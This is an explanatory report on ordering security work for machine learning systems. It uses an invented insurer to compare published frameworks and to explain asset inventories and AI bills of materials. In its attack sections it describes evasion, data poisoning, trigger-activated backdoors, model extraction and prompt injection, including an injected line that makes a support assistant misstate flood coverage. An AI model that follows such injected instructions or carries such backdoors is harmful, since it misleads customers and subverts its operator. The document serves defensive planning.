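# Securing machine learning systems in phases: what to do first, what can wait, and what the published frameworks omit

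## What has to be protected in a machine learning system

Machine learning is a way of making software whose behaviour comes from examples. A developer collects data and runs a training algorithm on it. This produces a model, which is a large set of numbers called parameters that turn an input, such as a claim form or a photo, into an output, such as a score or an estimate. Securing such a system means protecting the parameters and the training data, as well as the servers, passwords and code that any software depends on.

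Adversarial machine learning is the research field that studies attacks on the statistical side of these systems, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of them. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies each attack by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most of the goals are old ones from computer security. An attacker may want to read something private (privacy compromise, in NIST's terms), change what the system does (integrity violation), or interrupt its service (availability breakdown). For generative systems, which produce text or images, NIST adds misuse enablement, which means getting the system to produce what its owner has tried to block.

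Take an invented insurer with three such systems. All of its figures are invented too.

- System A is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It scores claims for signs of fraud. The insurer trains it in-house on past claims and retrains it every week.
- System B assesses vehicle damage from 10,000 customer photos a month. The insurer downloaded an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anybody can download, and fine-tuned it, which is to say trained it further on the insurer's own photos.
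- System C is a support assistant. A supplier hosts the large language model behind it, and the assistant reads the insurer's policy documents to answer customers' questions.

The insurer has 60 person-weeks to spend on security in the first year.

### From past claims to next week's model

System A shows the whole cycle because the insurer runs every stage. Its model is trained on past claims. Each record holds what the claimant wrote, plus a label, "fraud" or "honest", that an investigator added later. An intruder in this store could read names, bank details and medical notes, or cut the data feed so that the model becomes outdated. An attacker may not need to break in to change the data, since claimants write part of it. A fraud ring that files a few hundred small, tidy claims adds a few hundred examples to the training data. The ring can't write the labels, though a corrupt investigator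 could. Vassilev and colleagues treat the lack of control over labels as a separate limit on the attacker, and call poisoning under this limit "clean-label".

During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model makes few errors on the labelled claims. At this stage the targets also include the training code, its settings and the open-source libraries it calls. Researchers have shown that an attacker can manipulate the randomness used in training neural networks, without changing the data, and so lower the model's accuracy on classes the attacker chooses. For System A, the obvious choice would be "fraud". The claims that the insurer holds back for testing also need protection, because an attacker who can alter them can hide the damage. Stopping the training job does less harm, because last week's model stays in service.

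Training produces a model artefact, the file or files that store the parameters and configuration. A thief who copies it can study the model and develop attacks with full knowledge of its internals, known as white-box attacks. Write access is worse because it lets an intruder replace the file. Deleting the file and its backups takes the service down until the insurer can train a replacement.

Once deployed, the model scores new claims, and the insurer passes the high-scoring ones to an investigator. Both the requests and the scores contain information an attacker might want. Anyone who files a claim also chooses part of the model's input, so an attacker can change the outcome at this stage without changing the model. An attacker can also interrupt the service by flooding it with requests or by using an energy-latency attack, which is more specific to machine learning and relies on inputs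 chosen to make the model use as much time and power as possible.

A week later the cycle runs again, with last week's claims in the training data. Suppose the insurer labels every uninvestigated claim as honest. Any fraud that System A missed then enters the training data as an honest claim, and the model gets slightly worse at catching the next one. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar weakness in industrial plants. Operators there often retrain their attack detectors on recent sensor readings because the readings drift as the plant runs. An attacker can imitate a corrupted sensor during retraining so that the detector later ignores a real attack. Retraining also exposes the data pipeline, 52 times a year on the invented weekly schedule. Communications of the ACM's *Strengthening Security Throughout the ML/AI Lifecycle* lists among the risks small, unnoticed changes to the steps that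 extract and transform the data, and harmful changes by employees with access to the pipeline.

The insurer sees much less of the cycle for the other two systems. Strangers collected the original data for System B and did the first and largest part of its training. For System C the insurer holds only the assistant's standing instructions, the policy documents and the credentials for the supplier's service, not the model itself. *SAFE-AI*, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, warns that third-party models may contain hidden vulnerabilities or malicious code, and that most organisations that acquire a large language model have little or no way to judge the risk of running it.

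### The attacks and their names

*Evasion* means altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. A customer might retouch a photo of a scratched door, perhaps too subtly for a person to notice, so that System B reports that the door needs replacing. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which pixel changes push the output furthest in the desired direction. An attacker without them can send variants and see what the model returns. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need under 1,000 queries, which would be up to a tenth of System B's invented monthly traffic. That many queries would be conspicuous from one account but much less so if spread across fifty. Attacks built on one model also often work on another, so an attacker may need few queries or none. For System B, the attacker can download the same open-weight model that the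 insurer started from and practise on that.

*Poisoning* means altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. If the fraud ring's tidy claims all come from one repair garage, System A may learn to treat that garage's invoices as a sign of honesty. NIST uses the word for any interference with a model during training, and calls this narrower case data poisoning. Some poisoning degrades the whole model, which ordinary accuracy figures will usually reveal. Targeted poisoning changes the answer in only a few cases and is much harder to notice.

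A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, System B might report a write-off whenever a photo shows a small yellow sticker on the bumper. If the insurer's test photos contain no yellow stickers, the tests won't reveal the backdoor. Attackers can poison the training data to plant a backdoor, or publish a model that already contains one for others to download. The textbook chapter *Security & Privacy* gives an example of the second method, in which an image model in a public repository works normally except that it misses pedestrians in clothes with a certain pattern. Fine-tuning a model may not remove a backdoor, because researchers have built some that survive it.

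*Model extraction* means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. A competitor could submit thousands of photos to System B, record the estimates and train its own model on the pairs. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an exact copy is impossible, but a model that performs about as well is usually enough for a thief. It is also useful for practising evasion attacks.

*Inference of training data* means using the model to learn about the data it was trained on. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. Training minimises a model's error on the examples it has seen, so in a simple version of the attack, an unusually small error on a record suggests that the record was in the set. If the insurer had trained System A only on claims that its investigators examined, finding a neighbour's claim in the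 set would reveal that the neighbour had been investigated. Other attacks reconstruct records or estimate what share of the training set has some sensitive attribute.

*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in text that a language model reads so that the model follows them against its operator's wishes. NIST calls it direct when the user types the instructions and indirect when they are in a document or web page. Someone who can edit one of the insurer's policy documents could add a line instructing System C to tell every customer that flood damage is covered, and it might do so.

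*Tampering with model artefacts* means changing or replacing the stored model. An intruder with write access might replace System A's file with a version that gives one garage's claims a low score. NIST's nearest term is model poisoning, which includes supplier models that contain malicious code.

Who can mount each attack depends largely on what the attacker has to control. In the taxonomy's terms, somewhat simplified:

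| Attack | What the attacker has to control | Main damage |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The input; queries or knowledge of the model help | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Part of the training data | Integrity or availability |
| Backdoor | Training data, training code or the model, and later an input with the trigger | Integrity |
| Model extraction | Queries to the model | Privacy (here, the model's own secrecy) |
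| Inference of training data | Queries to the model | Privacy |
| Prompt injection | The user's message, or a document the model reads | Any of the three, or misuse |
| Tampering with model artefacts | The stored model | Integrity or availability |

### Old weaknesses and new ones

An attacker with a stolen administrator password can read System A's training data, overwrite its model artefact and switch the service off without knowing any machine learning. A vulnerable package in the training code can give an attacker much the same access. In AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues point out that AI is software and inherits many weaknesses of the software supply chain, but they leave attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Anyone who used AI 100-2 as a complete checklist would therefore miss the stolen password. The people who build models may miss it too. *Summary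 of Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, based on a July 2022 workshop and published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that AI developers often do not give security priority.

A machine learning system learns behaviour that nobody wrote down. When a conventional program approves a claim it should have stopped, a developer can usually find the faulty rule, correct it and release the fix. System A has no such rule, only parameters that together produce a low score. The insurer can retrain it with more examples, but this may fix that case and leave similar ones wrong. In older work on disclosing such flaws, CSET concluded that patches often fix them only partly, at significant expense or with a loss of performance.

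Vassilev and colleagues recount one study of evasion that bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs and another that defeated 13 published defences. Modern cryptography often rests on formal proofs that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Widely used learning algorithms have no such proofs, so people rely on defences that appear to work until somebody breaks them.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. But a language model receives its instructions and the text it is working on through the same channel, and current techniques for keeping the two apart don't stop every attack.

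Models are also harder to inspect than code. A buyer can often audit open-source code, but may have no way to find a vulnerability among a model's parameters. Theorists have described backdoors that are undetectable in principle, although it is not yet known whether they are practical.

Tampering with System A's artefact or rewriting its labels normally starts with access that the attacker should not have, so ordinary access control is a substantial defence against both. It does very little against a customer who retouches a photo, queries System B for months or types instructions to System C, or against the fraud ring that poisons System A by filing claims, because they all use the service as customers do.

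### Why the order matters

The insurer's hypothetical budget of 60 person-weeks is a little more than one full-time employee's work for a year. Split equally, that is 20 weeks for each of the three systems, and a week spent on one defence can't be spent on another.

Some controls are also useless until others exist. Nobody can check that System A is running the approved file unless someone has recorded which file the insurer approved and where it is. A cap on photos per customer needs logins that tell customers apart. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) is an early draft that adapts the agency's general catalogue of security controls to systems like A and B. It assumes that the organisation has already put NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems in place, though it invites other approaches. An organisation without that standard set would be working in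 the wrong order if it started with the adapted controls.

Defenses also vary enormously in the work and computation they require. A publisher can post a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, and anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and compare. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this basic integrity check for training data, and it would take a few minutes for System B's downloaded model. A match proves only that the file is the one the publisher released, so a backdoor that the publisher put there would pass. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs deliberately altered to fool it, takes a lot of computation because the developer has to keep generating new altered inputs as training proceeds. It also usually reduces accuracy on normal inputs. One method for judging whether a model contains a backdoor requires training thousands of other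 models first, which is unlikely to be practical for an insurer that can spare little more than one person.

NIST's taxonomy does not cover which of these to buy first. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out how an organisation should make decisions about its AI systems given the attacks and the limits of the defences. They also don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application.

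## The order that published roadmaps recommend

Many security frameworks list controls in no particular order. Among the publications that do help with the order, only *Security & Privacy*, a chapter of a Harvard-based textbook on machine learning systems, gives a roadmap in the usual sense, with phases to finish one after another. NIST has rated general security outcomes by their urgency for AI. A Canadian research team has built security into the process of developing a model, and the US Defense Department sorts its priorities by the stage a system has reached. RAND, a US research organisation, has also ranked controls. The other four start in different places, largely because their writers assume different things about what an organisation already has.

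### The textbook's three phases

The roadmap begins with the controls that remove the most risk for the least complexity and ends with those that need the most expertise.

- Phase 1 is mostly ordinary security. People and services get only the permissions they need, and administrators log in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The organisation encrypts stored data and network traffic, and logs access to its data and models. It also rejects malformed requests, limits how many a user can send and watches for unusual use. Developers scan the libraries they rely on for known vulnerabilities and store models in a format that lets them check a file's integrity.
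- Phase 2 covers privacy, the model itself, the training infrastructure and legal compliance. The privacy techniques include differential privacy, which adds calculated noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the result, and federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. The organisation encrypts its model files, watches for extraction, separates training from other work and records the provenance of its data.
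- Phase 3 is for systems that face advanced attackers. It includes adversarial training, monitoring for the effects of poisoning, secure hardware and incident response, which means the procedures for containing an attack and recovering from it.

Phase 1 needs only standard IT security skills, while Phase 3 may need specialists or outside consultants. Some hardware is also expensive. The chapter prices a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys, at $20,000 to more than $100,000. An insurer with 60 person-weeks has good reason to like this order, because requiring a second factor for administrators' logins would protect all three of its systems within days.

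None of the phases includes making an inventory or a threat model. Phase 1 calls for access control on every component of the machine learning system, which is hard to do without a list of the components. *Security & Privacy* does call for threat modelling across the whole lifecycle in its list of common mistakes. It also advises organisations to adapt the sequence to their own threat model, so they need one to use the roadmap properly.

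The chapter suggests how different industries might adapt the phases. Healthcare organisations might bring the privacy controls forward, makers of self-driving vehicles might move quickly to adversarial robustness, and financial institutions might concentrate on the data protection in Phase 1. An insurer that followed the last suggestion would encrypt its past claims and log who reads them. That is worth doing for System A but would do little for System C, whose most obvious weakness is prompt injection, an attack that none of the three phases mentions.

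Incident response comes last, which is the hardest part of the order to defend. The logs from Phase 1 would help an investigator, but the procedures for restoring an earlier model and isolating contaminated data don't arrive until Phase 3. If the insurer discovers in its fourth month that the fraud ring has poisoned System A, it will need a copy of the last good model and someone with the authority to restore it. Keeping old copies costs very little, and assigning that authority takes little effort. Forensic analysis of a poisoned model is difficult and can reasonably wait.

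The roadmap also requires each phase to be fully in place and stable before the next begins. The rule is reasonable, because a small team that starts everything at once may finish nothing, and half-installed access control can usually be bypassed. However, the chapter recommends penetration tests, exercises in which staff play the attacker, and compliance audits to guide progress, but does not specify what results would let a team move to the next phase. Following the rule literally would also delay some work that takes little effort but can't be done later, such as recording the provenance of training data, which is in Phase 2. If Phase 1 took the insurer six months, System A would have retrained about 26 times on data whose origin nobody had written down.

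The roadmap cites no study of organisations that followed it, so the argument for its order relies on reasoning about cost and risk, which is strongest for the first half of Phase 1.

### NIST's ratings

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations of any kind. Its current version, 2.0, lists 106 outcomes that an organisation should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of its software. They fall under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) proposes priorities for these outcomes in the light of AI. It is a preliminary draft, numbered IR 8596 and published in December 2025.

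Each outcome gets three ratings, one for securing AI systems, one for using AI in cyber defence and one for resisting attackers who use AI. For example, maintaining and replacing software, which includes patching, gets a 3 for securing AI systems but a 1 for resisting attackers who use AI, because such attackers may find unpatched code faster. The ratings for securing AI systems apply to the insurer's three systems, but the insurer as a whole also has to resist attackers who use AI.

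NIST rates outcomes 1, 2 or 3 by priority. Those rated 1 are high priority, to address first as resources allow, and those rated 2 are moderate priority, to take up next. Those rated 3 are "foundational", or generally important but perhaps less urgent. For securing AI systems, NIST rates 6 of the 31 outcomes under Govern as high priority, along with 6 of the 21 under Identify and 7 of the 22 under Protect. Under Detect, 2 of the 5 outcomes for continuous monitoring are high priority: monitoring outside suppliers, and monitoring the hardware, software and data of running systems.

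Some of the tasks in the textbook roadmap have a close match among the outcomes, and the two orders agree less than one might expect:

| Task | Phase in *Security & Privacy* | Rating by Megas and colleagues for securing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of data and its metadata | None | 1 |
| Inventory of software, services and systems | None | 2 |
| Identifying and recording threats | None | 1 |
| Setting and reviewing access permissions | 1 | 1 |
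| Authenticating users and services | 1 | 3 |
| Protecting stored data | 1 | 1 |
| Protecting data in transit | 1 | 3 |
| Keeping logs | 1 | 1 |
| Resilience, including hardening models | 3 | 2 |
| Incident response plans | 3 | 3 |

In asset management, 3 of the 7 outcomes get a 1: maps of network traffic, inventories of data, and the management of systems and data throughout their lives. Megas and colleagues want the data inventory to include transformations that happen only in memory during training, because a record of the stored files alone would not show what the model learned from. For System B, this would mean recording how the training code crops or recolours each photo. The software inventory gets a 2 because it can be hard to tell which systems have AI built in, especially those bought from outside. The inventory of suppliers' services also gets a 2, because it is important but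 AI doesn't change how it is made. The hardware inventory gets a 3.

In risk assessment, finding vulnerabilities, identifying threats and estimating their likelihood and impact all get a 1, while using that information to decide what to treat first and choosing the response both get a 3. An organisation that worked strictly down the ratings would collect information about threats and then put off using it. NIST gives the last two steps a lower priority because it sees nothing specific to AI in them, and it notes beside both that standard cybersecurity practice applies.

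In data security, protecting stored data gets a 1, as does protecting data in use, since a model may reveal whatever it has access to. Backups get a 2 and data in transit gets a 3. An insurer with no network encryption would be badly mistaken to leave it until last. NIST assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, which would normally have dealt with network encryption. An organisation without one would need to start with many of the 3s.

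Incident response plans get a 3 on the same assumption, but the draft contains AI-specific procedures for this outcome: cutting back the data, tools and networks that the model can reach, finding the problem in the logs, and restoring a stable version of the model and perhaps an earlier version of the dataset. The insurer can't do any of this quickly unless it has prepared. Including suppliers in incident planning and having tested backups of models and clean training data each get a 2.

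Megas and colleagues call their ratings subjective, based on observations in the field, expert judgement or both. They add that "foundational" does not mean low priority, that every outcome deserves consideration, and that an organisation may reasonably rate an outcome higher or lower than they do. Unlike the textbook's phases, the ratings don't account for difficulty. They also don't show which outcomes depend on others. For example, finding vulnerabilities in assets is rated 1 and the inventory is rated 2, although it is difficult to find vulnerabilities in a system that is missing from the inventory. The ratings are better used to check a plan for omissions than as the plan itself.

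The recommendations in NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile may well change. The public could comment until 30 January 2026, and NIST held a workshop on the draft that month. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the main themes, including the profile's stability over time, the need for consistent terms, and more specific guidance based on risk, for example through use cases. Three online working sessions followed in April and May. On 14 November 2026, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* web page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

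The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", requires US executive departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST renamed a related project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October and left its earlier publications unchanged, according to the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The same profile is therefore called the "Cyber AI Profile" in the draft and the "Cyber SI Profile" on the website. The new terms apply regardless of how capable a system is, so the insurer's fraud classifier is an SI system in current US government usage.

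### Security from the design stage

MLOps (machine learning operations) is the set of practices teams use to build, deploy, monitor and retrain models. In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add security to each stage, starting with design. They argue that isolated defences and patches after deployment can't adequately fix the weaknesses of machine learning, and that the right defences depend on the system's threat model, so medical diagnosis and autonomous driving need different ones. Teams using their method identify the threats that apply at each stage of development, then choose controls to match.

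Zhang and colleagues also assign the work to eight roles. A solution architect, for example, needs deep knowledge of threat modelling, and a "SecMLOps engineer" runs security tests and handles incidents. The insurer would have to give most of these roles to one or two people. Timing is a bigger problem, because all three of its systems are already running and past the design stage. The insurer could still apply the method whenever it replaces a model or changes a data source.

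The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) sets out priorities for each stage of a system's life, from design and development through deployment and monitoring to decommissioning. Before any of this, the owner has to establish what types of information the system handles and how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. DoD wants this done as early as possible because it determines which controls apply. For each stage, the guide matches threats to recommended controls, drawing heavily on ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

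Stages are a good way to organise work on one new system, but they help less in choosing between several existing ones. System A passes through data collection, training and deployment every week, so priorities from nearly every stage apply to it at once. DoD acknowledges that the AI lifecycle is not necessarily linear. It doesn't apply the guide retroactively, but it tells its organisations to use the guide when they upgrade an existing system, where feasible, and in their annual review of controls.

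Two of DoD's rules would also suit an insurer. A system owner who departs from the standard controls must document the departure in the system's security plan and track any remaining risk until someone resolves it. This lets a team postpone a control without losing track of it. DoD also asks teams to work out which protections a model inherits from the infrastructure beneath it. If two systems run on the same servers, one good set of access controls on those servers protects both.

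### Controls first or threats first

The case for starting with baseline controls is that they help under almost any threat model. An attacker with an administrator's password can do so much harm to System A that the account needs a second factor under any plausible analysis. Most baseline controls also require no knowledge of machine learning, so the existing IT staff can begin immediately. Threat modelling can go on for months, since there is always another attacker to consider, and weak passwords would remain in use if the baseline controls had to wait for it.

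People who would start with the threat model reply that baseline controls also take time, and that a team without a threat model can easily spend that time on the wrong ones. For example, the roadmap's second phase includes encrypting model files, and an insurer might spend several weeks doing this thoroughly for System B. An attacker could still practise evasion on the public model that System B started from. Encryption would protect what the insurer's own photos added to the model, but it wouldn't stop a customer with a retouched picture of a door, who may be the more likely attacker. Zhang and colleagues also prefer targeted measures to generic IT practices in general.

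Neither side has much evidence. The textbook's order and NIST's ratings are matters of judgement, and DoD drew its priorities from interviews with its own experts, outside sources and internal analysis. Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on a pedestrian detection system to measure how well defences worked and how much they reduced its performance. Such experiments can show that a defence is worth having on that system, but not that an organisation which starts with threat modelling ends up safer than one which starts with passwords.

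The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds. The textbook chapter recommends threat modelling, even though its roadmap leaves it out. NIST rates identifying threats as a top priority for organisations that already have a security programme, and DoD starts from a standard set of controls and adjusts it. The sources still disagree about what an organisation should do first if it has neither good baseline controls nor a threat model, which is probably the position of many that have only recently started to use machine learning.

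Such an organisation can usefully ask whether a threat model could change its decision about each control. It wouldn't change the decision to require a second factor for administrators, close unused accounts, patch software or encrypt network traffic, because the answer is the same whoever the attacker is. It could change the decision about a limit on requests, although that is also in Phase 1 of the roadmap. To stop somebody from flooding System B, the insurer could set the limit at thousands of photos an hour. Evasion takes few queries, so a limit meant to hinder it would have to be far lower and cover groups of related accounts. The insurer can't choose a sensible number until it knows which attack it is trying to stop. It also needs a threat model to decide who can label claims in System A, where the threat may be one of the investigators.

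The two kinds of work can therefore happen at the same time. Suppose the insurer spends 12 of its 60 person-weeks on them in the first two months (these figures are invented, like the rest). An infrastructure engineer spends eight weeks on the controls that no threat model would change, and starts saving a copy of each week's approved model for System A. Meanwhile, a claims investigator and one of System A's developers spend two weeks each listing what the insurer runs and writing short threat models.

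Each side will find things the other needs. While closing old accounts, the engineer may discover that a former contractor can still write to the store of labelled claims, a finding that belongs in both the inventory and the threat model. The investigator knows who needs to edit labels, so the engineer can set permissions to match. Request limits and the list of documents that System C may read stay provisional until the threat models are ready.

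Incident response can start in the same two months with a single page that lists who may switch off each system and what staff will do while it is off. For System A, that could mean restoring an earlier model, or sending more claims to investigators if nobody is sure which version is clean. The insurer has no model to restore for System C, but it can disconnect the assistant, cancel its credentials with the supplier and have people answer the questions.

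## Making the inventory

An asset inventory is a maintained record of every model, dataset, pipeline, service and supplier that an organisation's machine learning depends on. At the insurer, the investigator and the developer must produce both the inventory and their threat models in four person-weeks. They already know about Systems A, B and C, but they don't yet know everything those systems depend on or which AI tools other staff have started using on their own.

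### Where to look

Every place they could search has a blind spot, so they need several.

- Purchasing records and expense claims show paid subscriptions, including any that an employee bought on a company card. Free tools leave no trace there.
- Cloud accounts show hosted models, servers with graphics processors and stores of training data, but not an account that somebody opened privately.
- Code repositories show which programs load a machine learning library, download a public model or call a supplier's service. They miss whatever an analyst keeps on a laptop.
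- Network logs show connections to AI services, free ones included, unless staff use their own phones.
- Staff can explain what a tool is for and what they paste into it. Some will keep quiet if they expect to get into trouble, so the insurer should promise that they won't.

ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) also suggests checking browser records and the logs of single sign-on, which gives staff one login for many applications. It recommends searching before writing a policy, because a memo on acceptable use won't reveal that an analyst is pasting customer records into a public chatbot. Megas and colleagues see value in tracking traffic to and from model registries and dataset sources, mainly to detect attacks through suppliers. The same logs can help with the inventory, since a download from a public registry may be the first sign that a team has a new model.

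Each system they find needs an owner, meaning one named person rather than a team, who can approve changes to it or switch it off. If nobody is willing to own a system, the insurer should consider shutting it down.

The next step is to trace dependencies backwards from the running service. For System A, the trace goes from the scoring service to the model artefact, then to the weekly training job with its code, libraries and passwords, and finally to the past claims, the investigators' labels and the claims held back for testing.

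### How much AI use goes unrecorded

Staff use of AI tools without their employer's approval is usually called shadow AI, and most figures on it come from companies that sell products to address it. BlackFog, a security vendor, surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US. According to IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026), 49% used unapproved AI tools, and 58% of those people relied on free versions. A search of purchasing records alone would miss the free versions.

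Lenovo, which sells computers and AI services to businesses, got a lower figure in a survey of 6,000 employees at organisations with at least 1,000 staff. Up to a third used AI without oversight from the IT department, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. The two surveys used different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Even at Lenovo's figure, a company of 1,000 could have more than 300 people using AI without oversight.

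Larridin's *New study shows C-suite leaders highly confident in AI ROI* reports that 38% of organisations have a complete inventory of the AI applications they use. Larridin surveyed over 350 senior leaders at companies with 1,000 or more employees. It sells software for measuring AI use, so it benefits from an alarming result. The true figure may still be lower than 38%, because the leaders judged completeness themselves and couldn't count tools they had never heard of. In a related survey, Saviynt, which sells software for managing accounts and permissions, and the research group Cybersecurity Insiders questioned 235 security chiefs. Çıtak (2026) reports that 92% of the chiefs' organisations lacked full visibility of their "AI identities", roughly the accounts and credentials that AI tools use.

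IBM's 2026 data breach study covers 602 breached organisations. ComplexDiscovery reports that 43% had security incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier, and that 29% regularly audited for unapproved AI, down from 34%. IBM sells security products, so it has an interest in these findings. Its sample isn't random and changes each year, so the rise doesn't mean that the same companies got worse. Breached organisations may also know more about their shadow AI than others because they had to investigate.

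### Estimating what the search missed

Two separate searches can give a rough idea of how much is still missing. Suppose the investigator finds 20 AI tools and the developer finds 15, with 10 on both lists (invented figures again). Together they have found 25. The developer found 10 of the investigator's 20 tools, which is half. If the developer also found half of all the tools at the insurer, then 15 is half the total:

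20 × 15 / 10 = 30

About 5 tools would therefore remain unfound.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a tool on one list is no more likely than any other tool to be on the other. In practice, some tools are easier for anyone to find. For example, the insurer might really have 40 tools, of which 16 are conspicuous and 24 are obscure. Each search finds 12 of the conspicuous tools, while the investigator finds 8 of the obscure ones and the developer finds 3. If the searches are independent within each group, 9 conspicuous tools and 1 obscure tool will be on both lists. The lists again contain 20 and 15 tools, with 10 on both, so the formula again gives 30, but 15 tools are missing instead of 5.

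The estimate can also be too high. If the investigator looked only at invoices and the developer only at code written in-house, their lists would hardly overlap. With 3 tools in common, the formula would give 100. Careless matching can also raise the estimate, because the same tool may appear under its supplier's name on an invoice but only as a web address in the network log. Overlooking 2 of the 10 matches would raise the estimate from 30 to 37.5.

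Each person should therefore search a mixture of records, and the two need to agree beforehand on what counts as a tool and not compare notes until both have finished. Even then, 30 is probably too low, since conspicuous tools tend to turn up in any search. The estimate also excludes tools that neither person could have found, such as an app on somebody's own phone.

### What each record needs

People will leave a long inventory form half empty, so every field should help somebody make a decision. Nine fields are enough to start with. The entries below are invented examples.

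| Field | Entry for System B | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Assesses vehicle damage from customers' photos | Whether the insurer still needs the system |
| Owner | Head of motor claims | Who approves changes or switches it off |
| Model version and hash | Version 4 and the file's hash | Whether the running file is the approved one |
| Origin of the base model | Publisher, model name and download date | Whether a flaw in the public model affects System B |
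| Training data sources | Customers' photos and repair invoices | What to examine, and what to retrain, after poisoning |
| Who can write to the training data | Customers, garages and two engineers | Whose access to remove and whose data to check |
| Who can query the model | Policyholders and claims staff | Where to put limits on requests |
| What the output triggers | An estimate that a claims handler reviews | How much harm a wrong answer could do, and how fast |
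| Supplier | The cloud host | Whom to call in an incident, and what to require in the contract |

A list of server accounts doesn't show everyone who can write to the training data. For System A, it would include the former contractor but leave out the fraud ring.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. In July 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and agencies from 13 other countries published an updated guide to the minimum contents, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. It says each component needs a name, version, producer, identifier, licence and hash, along with its relationship to other components. If somebody discovers a flaw in an image-processing library, the insurer can search its SBOMs to see whether System B uses the affected version. An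 ordinary SBOM won't help if the problem is poisoned photos in a public dataset, because it doesn't have to list a model's training data.

A bill of materials for AI fills this gap. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of 50 minimum elements, in seven groups, to add to an ordinary SBOM. For models, they include training methods, a hash of the model file, and lineage, which covers any earlier model that the developer fine-tuned. For datasets, they include the origin, the collection and labelling methods, a hash, the sensitivity of the data and any other dataset it derives from. The list also covers data flows to outside services and AI-specific defences, such as adversarial training.

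CycloneDX and SPDX are two formats for such lists, and both have begun to add fields for AI. The G7 group doesn't prescribe a format, so the insurer can use whichever its suppliers and scanning tools support.

A valid file may still contain very little. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated CycloneDX files for 97,940 public models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. They used an open-source tool from the security project OWASP. Every file had the fields that the format requires, but the average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no file scored above 69. About 73% of the files gave a licence and 39% named a training dataset. Almost all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contained anything meaningful.

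The score depends on whether a field has an entry, not on whether the entry is true. Some of the gaps may come from the tool, since three of its five metadata fields were empty in almost every file. Still, if the insurer generated a file for System B's base model, it would probably learn the model's name and licence but not what the model was trained on.

Both guides recommend marking missing information as unknown. The insurer would mark the hash of System C's model as unknown, since only the supplier can compute it.

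The G7 list has no element for the person inside the organisation who is responsible for a system. The group also considered but left out an element for how much a system decides by itself, which would help in judging the damage from a compromise. The insurer should therefore keep its own record of who owns each system and what the system's output triggers, and attach the bill of materials to that record.

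### How inventories go wrong

Records go out of date. System A gets a new model every week, and nobody will keep typing in the hashes by hand. The training job can write the version, the hash and the dates of the training data into the record, and the release process can block any model that has no record. For purchased tools, the natural time to create a record is at the approval step, but ComplexDiscovery reports that only 38% of the organisations in IBM's study had a strict approval process for AI. Owners also leave, and checking their names against the staff list once a month takes a few minutes.

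AI features inside purchased software are easy to miss because the insurer may have bought the product years before it had any. If the supplier of its document management system adds a summarising feature in a routine update, there is no new invoice, and the network traffic goes to the same address as before. The insurer therefore has to ask each supplier whether the product has AI features, which of the insurer's data those features read and whether the insurer can turn them off. New contracts can require suppliers to give notice before they add such features.

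Teams also list their models but forget the data. In its guidance on assessing the security of AI systems, Microsoft treats each dataset as an asset with its own owner, source, version and hash. A subset counts as a separate dataset, so System A's held-back test claims need their own entry. Microsoft recommends taking a model trained on untracked data out of production until its developers can match it to a known dataset. Applied strictly, this rule would shut down System B, because strangers collected most of its training data. The insurer can reasonably apply the rule to data it controls and record the rest as unknown.

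### The exit test

Somebody who didn't compile the inventory should test it in both directions. In one direction, the tester picks 30 items at random from what is running, such as servers, data stores, cloud charges and AI services in last week's network logs, and looks for their records in the inventory. All 30 must have one. If one item in ten had no record, a random sample of 30 would miss the problem about 4% of the time, compared with about 35% for a sample of 10.

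The insurer may well fail at the first attempt, because an estimated five tools are still unfound. If it does, the tester should add the missing item, work out which search should have found it, and repeat that search.

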